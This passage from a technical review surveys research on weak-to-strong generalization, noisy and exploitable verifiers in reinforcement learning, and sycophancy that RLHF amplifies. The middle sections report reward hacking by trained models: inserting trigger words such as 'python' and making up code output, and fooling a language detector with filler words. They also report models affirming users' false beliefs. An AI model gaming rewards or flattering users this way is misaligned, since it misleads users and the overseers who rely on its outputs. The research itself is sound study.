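In these accounts the student improves because something prevents it from copying the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a student may only be different from its teacher, not stronger, and so studies a student that can represent anything its teacher can.

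Both models are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so only the second layer learns. The teacher has relatively few random units and learns from unlimited correct labels, so all its error comes from its small size. The student is much wider. If it trained on the teacher's answers for long enough, it would reproduce them exactly and be no more accurate than the teacher.

The student can avoid much of the teacher's error because it learns some directions much faster than others. After training for a time $t$, it has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of the teacher's answer in a direction where its learning rate is $\lambda$. For the teacher that answers $4x_1 + 2x_2$ when the truth is $3x_1$, suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.01 for $x_2$. At $t = 5$ the student has learned 99% of the first part and 5% of the second, and its squared error is about 0.96. At $t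 = 500$ it has learned at least 99% of both, and its error is about 4.95, almost as high as the teacher's 5. Stopping early can therefore reduce the error the student inherits, as limited capacity did before, provided that the truth lies in the directions the student learns quickly and most of the teacher's error lies elsewhere.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the improvement. They measure errors on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is $L$, then for any stopping time

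$$\text{student error} \ge \tfrac{3}{4}L^2.$$

The square has a simple origin. The teacher's answer is the projection of the truth onto its few features, and projecting makes things smaller. If the truth is $f$, the teacher answers $(1-L)f$ plus something perpendicular to $f$. With an error of 0.1, for example, it gets only 90% of the truth's size. That shortfall contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the squared error, and the perpendicular part contributes the other 0.09. A student that filtered out the perpendicular part perfectly would still inherit the shortfall and end up with an error of 0.01. (The proven bound is slightly lower because some other filters do a little better.)

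So a student can be far better than its teacher only if the teacher is already good. At a teacher error of 0.9, the filtered student still has an error of 0.81. Training a second student on the first one's answers, then a third on the second's, doesn't get around the limit either. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student in such a chain can have an error below $L^2/4$, because the answers never grow back to the size of the correct ones.

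The limit depends on measuring squared error. Scaling up the filtered student's answers by the right factor would remove the shortfall, but finding that factor requires some knowledge of the truth. If only the sign of the answer matters, as in a yes/no task, an answer that is 10% too small is still correct.

In simulations with small networks using ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero, the best student error fell roughly as the teacher's error to the power 1.85. In linear networks the exponent was 2.03, in agreement with the theory. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, later showed that ReLU students can reach the full quadratic improvement on targets of a single degree of complexity, assuming that a standard Gaussian approximation holds. When the target mixes simple and complicated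 parts, the improvement can fall short of quadratic because no single stopping time suits every part.

### Errors that differ from teacher to teacher

Some of a teacher's error comes from chance, such as which examples it trained on. If many copies of a teacher were each trained on a different sample, their answers to a question might vary around an average with a variance of 4, and that average might be off by 1. Their mean squared error would be 5, of which 4 is variance and 1 is squared bias. A student that gave the average answer would have a squared error of only 1.

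*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can improve on its teacher by matching the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. In the paper's version of the misfit inequality, the student's expected error is at most the teacher's minus the misfit, plus a remainder that disappears when the student matches that average. The result doesn't require a convex set of functions or a student that can represent the truth. But it applies to averages over many training runs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular student improves.

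Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a similar conclusion from the order in which a linear model learns different directions. They divide the student's error into noise passed on from the teacher's training, the student's training error, and a mismatch between the features of the two models and the truth. When the teacher is weak, the student filters out much of this noise and recovers what the teacher would have learned under ideal conditions. That result may still be wrong if the teacher lacks features the task requires.

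In the random-feature networks, whether a teacher's error counts as random depends on what one averages over. Medvedev and colleagues' teacher has unlimited data, but its features are drawn at random, and another draw would have given different errors. When Oliveira and Paquette average over the draws, the student's bias falls during training while its variance rises, and by the end the two add up to the teacher's error. Stopping early avoids most of the variance, but the student's bias still includes the error common to all such teachers.

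*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for one nonlinear model that a pretrained student can learn easy features of the task from its teacher while its pretraining supplies harder ones that the teacher can't capture. It also shows that a linear student can compensate for a teacher that was regularized too weakly to keep it from fitting noise. So a student doesn't have to inherit the gaps in its teacher's knowledge, but it needs another source to fill them.

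### A biased teacher and a new set of examples

Liu and colleagues studied teachers that rely on image backgrounds, and also derived formulas for the teacher's and student's errors. These errors depend on the share of unusual images, such as cows on sand, in the teacher's training data ($\eta_\ell$), the student's training data ($\eta_u$) and the test data ($\eta_t$).

The formulas are simplest when the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels. Apart from a common factor for the noise in the teacher's training data, the errors are

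$$\text{teacher: } p + M(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + M(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the teacher uses. $M$ measures how different the usual and unusual images look to the teacher. The student has the advantage in the first term, because it uses fewer irrelevant features. It can lose that advantage in the second if its images come from a different mix than the teacher's. With $p = 2$, $M = 25$ and a test in which half the images are unusual, the formulas give these errors:

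| Unusual images in teacher's data | Unusual images in student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.25 | 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 6 | 5 |

In the second row the student does worse than its teacher, and more labels wouldn't help. With $p = 2$ and these shares, this happens whenever $M$ is above 12.5.

The last row is the most surprising. Balanced images remove most of the student's advantage when the teacher is biased, though they might be expected to help. Roughly, the teacher's background-related errors cancel out over the mix of images it learned from. Over a different mix, they leave a consistent error, which the student learns as part of the task.

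Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on four image datasets in which unusual images made up 0% to 5% of the original training data. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and trained only the final classifiers. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's average gain grew as its own data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from the original, biased data, the student's average gain was positive on all four datasets if its own data had the same bias, and the gain shrank as that data approached an even balance. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images followed the same pattern on the three datasets where the researchers could measure it. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident recovered some of the lost gain.

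The student's gain is measured relative to the teacher, and a biased teacher is easy to outperform, so the gain does not mean that biased data are good for the student. Collecting a more representative set of questions for the student will not automatically correct a bias in the labels.

### Beyond linear models

Most of these results concern linear models, or networks in which only the last layer is trained. The linear probes that OpenAI trained on imitable errors are of this kind, and they behaved as the projection formula predicts. But fine-tuning a whole language model also changes its features. Wu and colleagues defend the linear approach by citing earlier work in which fine-tuning behaved approximately like regression on fixed features. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to short fine-tuning runs, but a less certain one when training changes the model a great deal.

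The projection formula can fail even for linear students. Regularization often shrinks a student's outputs, and a teacher's exaggeration can then offset the shrinkage. In an example from Li and Cai, the correct value is 1 and the student learns half of its teacher's output. The student therefore outputs 0.5 when the teacher is perfect, but reaches the correct value when the teacher outputs 2.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features. Each input contains signals that indicate its correct class, which can be easy or hard to learn. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The teacher is a linear network that can do no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student is a nonlinear network that could in principle classify every input correctly.

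With plenty of data, the student can reach almost perfect accuracy even though all its labels come from the teacher. This is possible because enough inputs contain both kinds of signal. When a photograph shows a dog's face and tail, the teacher recognises the face and labels the photograph correctly, and the student learns from such labels that the tail also indicates a dog. The student can then classify photographs that show only the tail, where the teacher's labels are no better than chance.

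At that point the student still disagrees with many of its teacher's labels. When Oh and colleagues trained it further, until it fit every label, its error rose to about the teacher's. With less data, the student fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, and the amount of data determines whether it still does well on new inputs. So early stopping matters in this nonlinear model too, but only when data are abundant.

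### Does a more capable student inherit more?

Under the projection formula, each new direction that a student can represent lowers the floor by the square of the truth's component in that direction and raises the inherited error by the square of the teacher's error there. The extra capacity helps if the first square is larger. Giving $x_1$ to the student that had only $x_2$ lowers its error from 13 to 5, but giving $x_2$ to the student that had only $x_1$ raises its error from 1 to 5. Both students end up with $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they copy the teacher exactly.

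On this account, making a student more capable helps while it is still learning features the task needs, but hurts once it can only get better at imitating the teacher. This is consistent with the distillation experiments, in which students with enough data reached the same loss as their teacher.

Capacity also affects what a student learns first, which the projection formula leaves out. The student in the random-feature networks is so large that it could copy its teacher perfectly, yet early stopping lets it do much better. In a regression example from Xu and colleagues, a larger student is more certain to improve, because added capacity brings it closer to the average teacher while it still differs from its own teacher. When data are scarce, the larger model isn't always the stronger one. Charikar and colleagues found such a case, in which a less expressive model had the better features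 and should have been the student.

Compared with smaller language models, larger ones can usually represent more of a teacher's mistakes, but their pretraining may also make the correct answers quicker to learn than the mistakes. OpenAI's larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors, which suggests that the second effect was stronger in those short training runs. The theory gives no reason to expect the same result after much longer training, or with teachers whose mistakes are as easy to learn as the correct answers.

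## What happens when the errors are in the reward?

In most of the experiments so far, the supervisor supplied answers and the student learned to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers and the supervisor only scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores, called rewards, may come from a person, from a reward model that predicts people's preferences, or from a verifier, such as a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs tests on code.

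Ben's student could learn his mistake about double negatives, but it couldn't affect how many double negatives he labelled. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that the supervisor judges. If a verifier wrongly accepts one odd kind of answer, the student can write that kind more and more often, so an error that was rare at the start of training may affect nearly every answer by the end.

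Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method. The student writes several answers to the same question, and the training program computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the student learns nothing from that question.

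### Random errors in a verifier

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and describe the errors with two numbers. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that a wrong answer earns a reward, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that a correct answer doesn't. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, the average reward is

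$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group average removes the first $\rho^+$, because every answer gets it. What remains is the clean signal multiplied by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

When both error rates equal $\eta$, $J$ is $1-2\eta$, the same factor by which random errors narrowed the gaps between the customs official's rules.

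Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 0.1, so that $J$ is 0.7. Correct answers earn a reward 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. On a question that the student gets right half the time, the average reward is 0.55. Correct answers therefore earn 0.35 more than this on average, and wrong ones 0.35 less. With a perfect verifier both differences would be 0.5, so the signal still has the right direction but only 70% of its strength.

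Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives. This factor hardly matters for a student that is right half the time. But for one that is already right 99% of the time, the same verifier leaves only about 23% of the clean signal, so random errors slow the last improvements most.

When $J = 0$, correct and wrong answers earn rewards equally often, as when a verifier approves 90% of each. Training then has no signal favoring correct answers. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn rewards more often than correct ones, so training makes them more common.

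Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share $p$ of the student's answers that are wrong. In the simplest case,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -k\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $k$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For any positive $J$, $p$ eventually falls to zero, so random errors change the speed of learning but not the end point. The equation also implies that a question the student never gets right will stay that way, since there is no correct answer to reward.

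They tested this by randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. Each result is an average over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
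| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Before training, the student solved about 12.8% of the problems. It gained 5.8 points when $J$ was 0.7, compared with 8 points with a perfect verifier. When $J$ was only slightly below zero, it lost almost all its ability. The runs were too short to show whether students trained with a noisy verifier would eventually have caught up with the one trained with a perfect verifier.

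The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because of $\sigma(p)$. For a student that is wrong 87% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.19 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives. By the equation, learning is 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. For a student that is right 87% of the time, learning is faster with the false positives, so false positives aren't always the more harmful kind of random error.

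### The lasting cost of random errors

Some students tolerate a lot of random noise. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi report, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30%. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicted slow learning, not collapse.

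El Mansouri and colleagues found that the same $J$ can come with very different drops in accuracy. With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% on grade-school problems instead of 78.4%. With the two rates swapped, Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.8 points on the harder MATH problems, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 39.5%. $J$ was 0.7 in all three cases. Across all their tests with artificial noise, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

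They also prove that random errors can lower the end point itself when training includes a KL penalty, a common extra term that keeps the student close to its original behaviour. Noise weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the student moves less far before the two balance. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their equation. Their more optimistic result holds only without the penalty, which they left out of their experiments.

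Part of the damage may come from the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the student. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping raised a noisy run's accuracy by about 6 points.

How the errors are grouped matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. In their main experiment, they reversed the verdicts for whole groups of answers. When they did this to up to 20% of groups, the student's score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with clean rewards. At 30% of groups it stayed within about 2 points, and from 40% of groups onward it dropped sharply. With only 90 test problems, these differences are uncertain by several points.

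Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. At a rate of 10%, the other 90% of groups still push the student in the right direction at full strength. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the verdicts on individual answers at the same rate, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 85.4%, though each of these two results comes from only two runs. Scattered errors do more harm because they change how answers compare within their group.

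$J$ also fails in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards, with $J = 0$, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining, which would explain why it could often complete them from the first 60% of the text.

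### Wrong answers in the answer key

A verifier can also apply its rule perfectly but have the wrong answer key for a question. It then rejects every correct answer to that question, so $\rho^-$ is 1 and $J$ is $-\rho^+$, which is never positive. Reliable keys for other questions don't change this, just as a low average error rate didn't protect the inputs that were past their tipping point.

Earlier studies had reported that models could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one set of supposedly wrong answers, drawn from a model's own mistakes. They removed 16.4% of the set, mostly because the answers were correct but written differently from the official answer, or because the problem had more than one solution.

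Trained with wrong answer keys on the remaining 12,769 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up 9 points less accurate on MATH-500 than with correct keys. It did no better than when it was rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over several sets of problems. Using random numbers as keys was even worse, leaving the student less accurate than before training. Any answer that matched a random key was almost certainly wrong, so nearly all rewards went to mistakes.

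Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and found that 372 contained errors. They corrected these and trained five models on both versions. Training on the original labels led to accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

### Rewards that a student can trigger

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, plus any wrong answer containing the word "python", and 2% of a student's wrong answers contain that word. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is 0.02 and $J$ is 0.98, so the verifier looks almost perfect. But answers with the word always earn a reward, while other answers earn one only if they are correct, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, $\rho^+$ is 1 and $J$ is 0. Random errors can't cause this, because the student can't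 make them more frequent.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the student can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps and then measured how often a single sampled answer was correct.

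| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

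Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. The random errors mostly lowered accuracy by a few points, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The false positives with a trigger did far more damage. The general pattern was the same in three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

The two trigger words had different effects because the student answered differently after each one. A student that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the sum, mostly correctly, but it stopped improving because the verifier rewarded nearly all its answers, right or wrong. With "python", the student learned to write code and then make up the code's output. The verifier rewarded this every time, so the student unlearned arithmetic it had been able to do.

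Egashira and colleagues measured the difference with what they call conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give the untrained model's answers that contain the trigger. A negative value means that these answers are worse than average. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern.

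| Phrase that earned a reward | Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases were about equally bad signs, but only the common one, "reason step by", left the student repeating the instructions instead of answering. The rarer phrase disappeared, probably because the student was rewarded for correct answers without the phrase more often than it happened to produce the phrase.

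The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower, but the students no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they ignored the word and learned almost normally, likely because a trick that works half the time earns less reward than doing the arithmetic once the student gets most sums right.

Reducing the number of errors in the reward can make students worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the students did worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught them to guess too high or too low.

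Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a student can learn to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the student can't avoid the error and has nothing to learn from on that topic.

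Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the student. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model judged the answers and tended to approve generic openings. By the end, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, a student with a similar judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly by giving empty answers. In a third study, incomplete unit tests did less harm. They raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the student didn't learn to seek out the gaps in the tests.

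### Raters who prefer agreement

Reward models for chatbots learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, and those choices have a well-documented bias towards agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A model that affirms a user's false belief because of this bias is called sycophantic.

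Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this bias passes from the raters to the chatbot. In the standard model of preferences, the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training with a KL penalty ideally multiplies the original probability of each response $y$ by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward $r(y)$:

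$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose that 55% of the time, raters choose a response that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it. The reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If $\beta$ is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training now agrees 88% of the time, a much stronger bias than the raters' 55%.

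If 55% of the choices had favoured the correction, the same training would have reduced agreement from 50% to 12%. Like lowering the temperature, optimisation amplifies whichever preference leads in the reward, which removes random disagreement among raters but enlarges a shared bias. The effect is smaller in absolute terms when the model is already confident. For example, a 55% majority for agreement would raise a model's rate of agreement from 1% to 7%.

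The strength of the raters' preferences matters as well as their direction, because the reward reflects the average log-odds. Suppose there are ten equally common pairs, and raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine of them and 1% of the time in the tenth. Raters favour agreement in most pairs, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement is −0.28, so the reward favours correction.

To test real reward models, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections usually got the higher average score, but on about 30–40% of prompts the agreeing responses did.

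They then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Some of this follows from how they sorted the prompts, but they had measured the reward gaps on a different model's responses. They also compared a chatbot before and after full reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards across the whole set of prompts.

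Collecting preferences from people on both sides of an issue won't necessarily cancel this bias, because a reward model can learn to favour agreement with whichever view the user holds. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't yet tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt and take the agreeing response to be correct.

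## Which methods reduce the copying of systematic errors?

Collecting more labels from the same supervisor only reinforces a mistake like Ben's. Adding random errors to hide the pattern doesn't work either. If someone flips 20% of Ben's labels at random, 80% of his double negatives still have the wrong label, so the student's best guess stays the same. Burns and colleagues found that linear probes removed random flips but kept the weak model's own errors. When they added random noise to weak labels while fine-tuning whole language models, the students imitated the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

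The researchers also tried several standard remedies for noisy labels, including stronger limits on the size of the weights, training only small add-on modules, and a loss designed for label noise. None gave a significant improvement, though they weren't fully tuned. Keeping only the 5–20% of labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. This filter wouldn't remove Ben's errors about double negatives, because he is confident in them.

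Since Ben would give the same labels whether or not two negatives cancel, any method that corrects his errors needs another source of information. The easiest source to use is the strong model itself, which may have learned how double negatives work during pretraining.

### Letting the student overrule its labels

The confidence loss adds the student's own answers to its training labels. For a yes/no task, Burns and colleagues define it as

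$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The student's rounded answer, $\hat f_t(x)$, is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Training with this loss is the same as training on a mixed label, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha \hat f_t$.

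Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student leans towards "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the mixed label is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0$, or about 0.23. Ordinary training would have pushed the student towards "yes", but this label keeps it at "no".

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task mainly from the supervisor's labels at first. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and from then on the mixed label is always on the same side as the student's current answer, however confident the supervisor is. The supervisor's labels can still lower the student's confidence and gradually shift its answers.

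A student trained only to agree with its own answers could answer "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their datasets because the two answers were equally common. On an unbalanced task, someone would have to estimate the right proportion from the supervisor's labels, which may be biased. Balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method doesn't extend easily to essays or programs.

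The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the students repeated fewer of its mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the ground truth more often than with the labels it had trained on. Students trained with the confidence loss also learned fewer errors late in training. Stopping at the best moment would have added only about 5 percentage points to their PGR, compared with 15 under naive training.

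The loss did slightly worse than naive training when supervisor and student were close in ability. This is probably because it reinforces whichever answer the student already favours, and a student only slightly better than its supervisor will often favour the wrong one. In EleutherAI's later tests with open models, the loss made little difference.

The confidence loss had its worst result, an average PGR of 0.046, when each prompt included the supervisor's verdict. A likely reason is that the student learned to copy the verdict early on, while $\alpha$ was still small, so the extra term then reinforced the supervisor's answers instead of the student's own. The confidence loss, then, works only if the strong model's prior favours the right answer and the student reaches that answer before it learns to imitate the supervisor.

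Developers can sometimes strengthen the prior without any labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, ignoring which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10–20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. However, people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the text may have given the student examples of good answers.

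### Retraining on the student's most confident answers

Liu and colleagues, who studied teachers that rely on image backgrounds, use the student's confidence to choose its training examples. They first train the student on all the teacher's labels. They then select the images on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the teacher's labels for those images alone, using the generalized cross-entropy loss

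$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $q$ is close to 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, each label's push on the student shrinks by a factor of $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, a label to which the student gives a probability of 81% keeps 90% of its push, while a label at 1% keeps only 10%. Labels that contradict a confident student therefore have little effect.

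The researchers tested this method in settings where vanilla training had done poorly. In these settings, either the teacher was biased and the student's images were balanced, or the reverse. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 cases, and the mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. For accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, the mean relative improvement ranged from 3.8% to 21.1% across the three datasets where they could measure it.

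With a biased teacher, most of the benefit came from selecting a confident subset of the images. Retraining on all the images lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while switching back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The confident subset contained fewer unusual images, such as cows on sand, so the student's training images became more like the teacher's. The paper's theory recommends this, but the selection works by dropping many of the examples where the teacher's labels are unreliable.

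The student's confidence also depends on the teacher, because the student has already trained on the teacher's labels when the selection takes place. A student that had fully learned Ben's rule would be very confident about double negatives, so the filter would keep them. The method can help only if the student's prior kept it from fully learning the mistake during the first round. The evidence comes only from image classifiers whose pretrained network stayed fixed. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss without the selection step.

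### Learning where the supervisor goes wrong

Someone with correct labels for a similar task can use them to find out what kinds of mistakes a supervisor makes. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this for weak models in *Trust Functions*. They record a weak model's internal activations at the end of each of its answers to questions with known answers, then train a small network to predict from those activations whether the answer is right. They use this network to score the weak model's answers to new questions and train the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

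For general knowledge, the scoring network was trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and used on five others. The weak Qwen3 model was right on about 53% of test questions, but 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The table compares students trained on filtered labels with students trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels or correct labels.

| Task | Teacher and student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
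|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1 billion to 13 billion parameters | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 billion to 8 billion | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1 billion to 13 billion | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

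Filtering helped in every row. In the last row, the student did better than with correct labels, so filtering did more than remove mistakes. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. So most of the advantage over ordinary correct labels came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, because the student scored only 35.9% with random puzzles of the same difficulty.

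Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used each student to label data for the next larger one. In chess, the largest Qwen3 model reached 48.2% with a filtered chain and 39.1% with an unfiltered one. The filtered chain used additional information, because they used the large supply of solved puzzles to train new scoring networks along the way. Burns and colleagues had found that an unfiltered chain helped in chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

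A scoring network of this kind can find mistakes without using the strong model's prior, but it depends on the supervisor making similar mistakes on the labelled task and the new one. It became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't be applied directly to human supervisors, because nobody can record a rater's internal activations. A version for people would have to predict errors from the question, the rater's past record or other visible signs.

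If the filter removes every double negative that Ben labelled, the student learns neither his rule nor the right one from the labels, and has to rely on its pretraining. This can fail, as it did when Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks were much more encouraging. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a theoretical model, where a more informative supervisor lowers the student's error but can't make up for pretraining that doesn't fit the task.

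### Methods found by AI agents

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, work on chat preferences. Within five days, the agents raised the PGR from 0.23, the best result of the human-tuned methods, to 0.97. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

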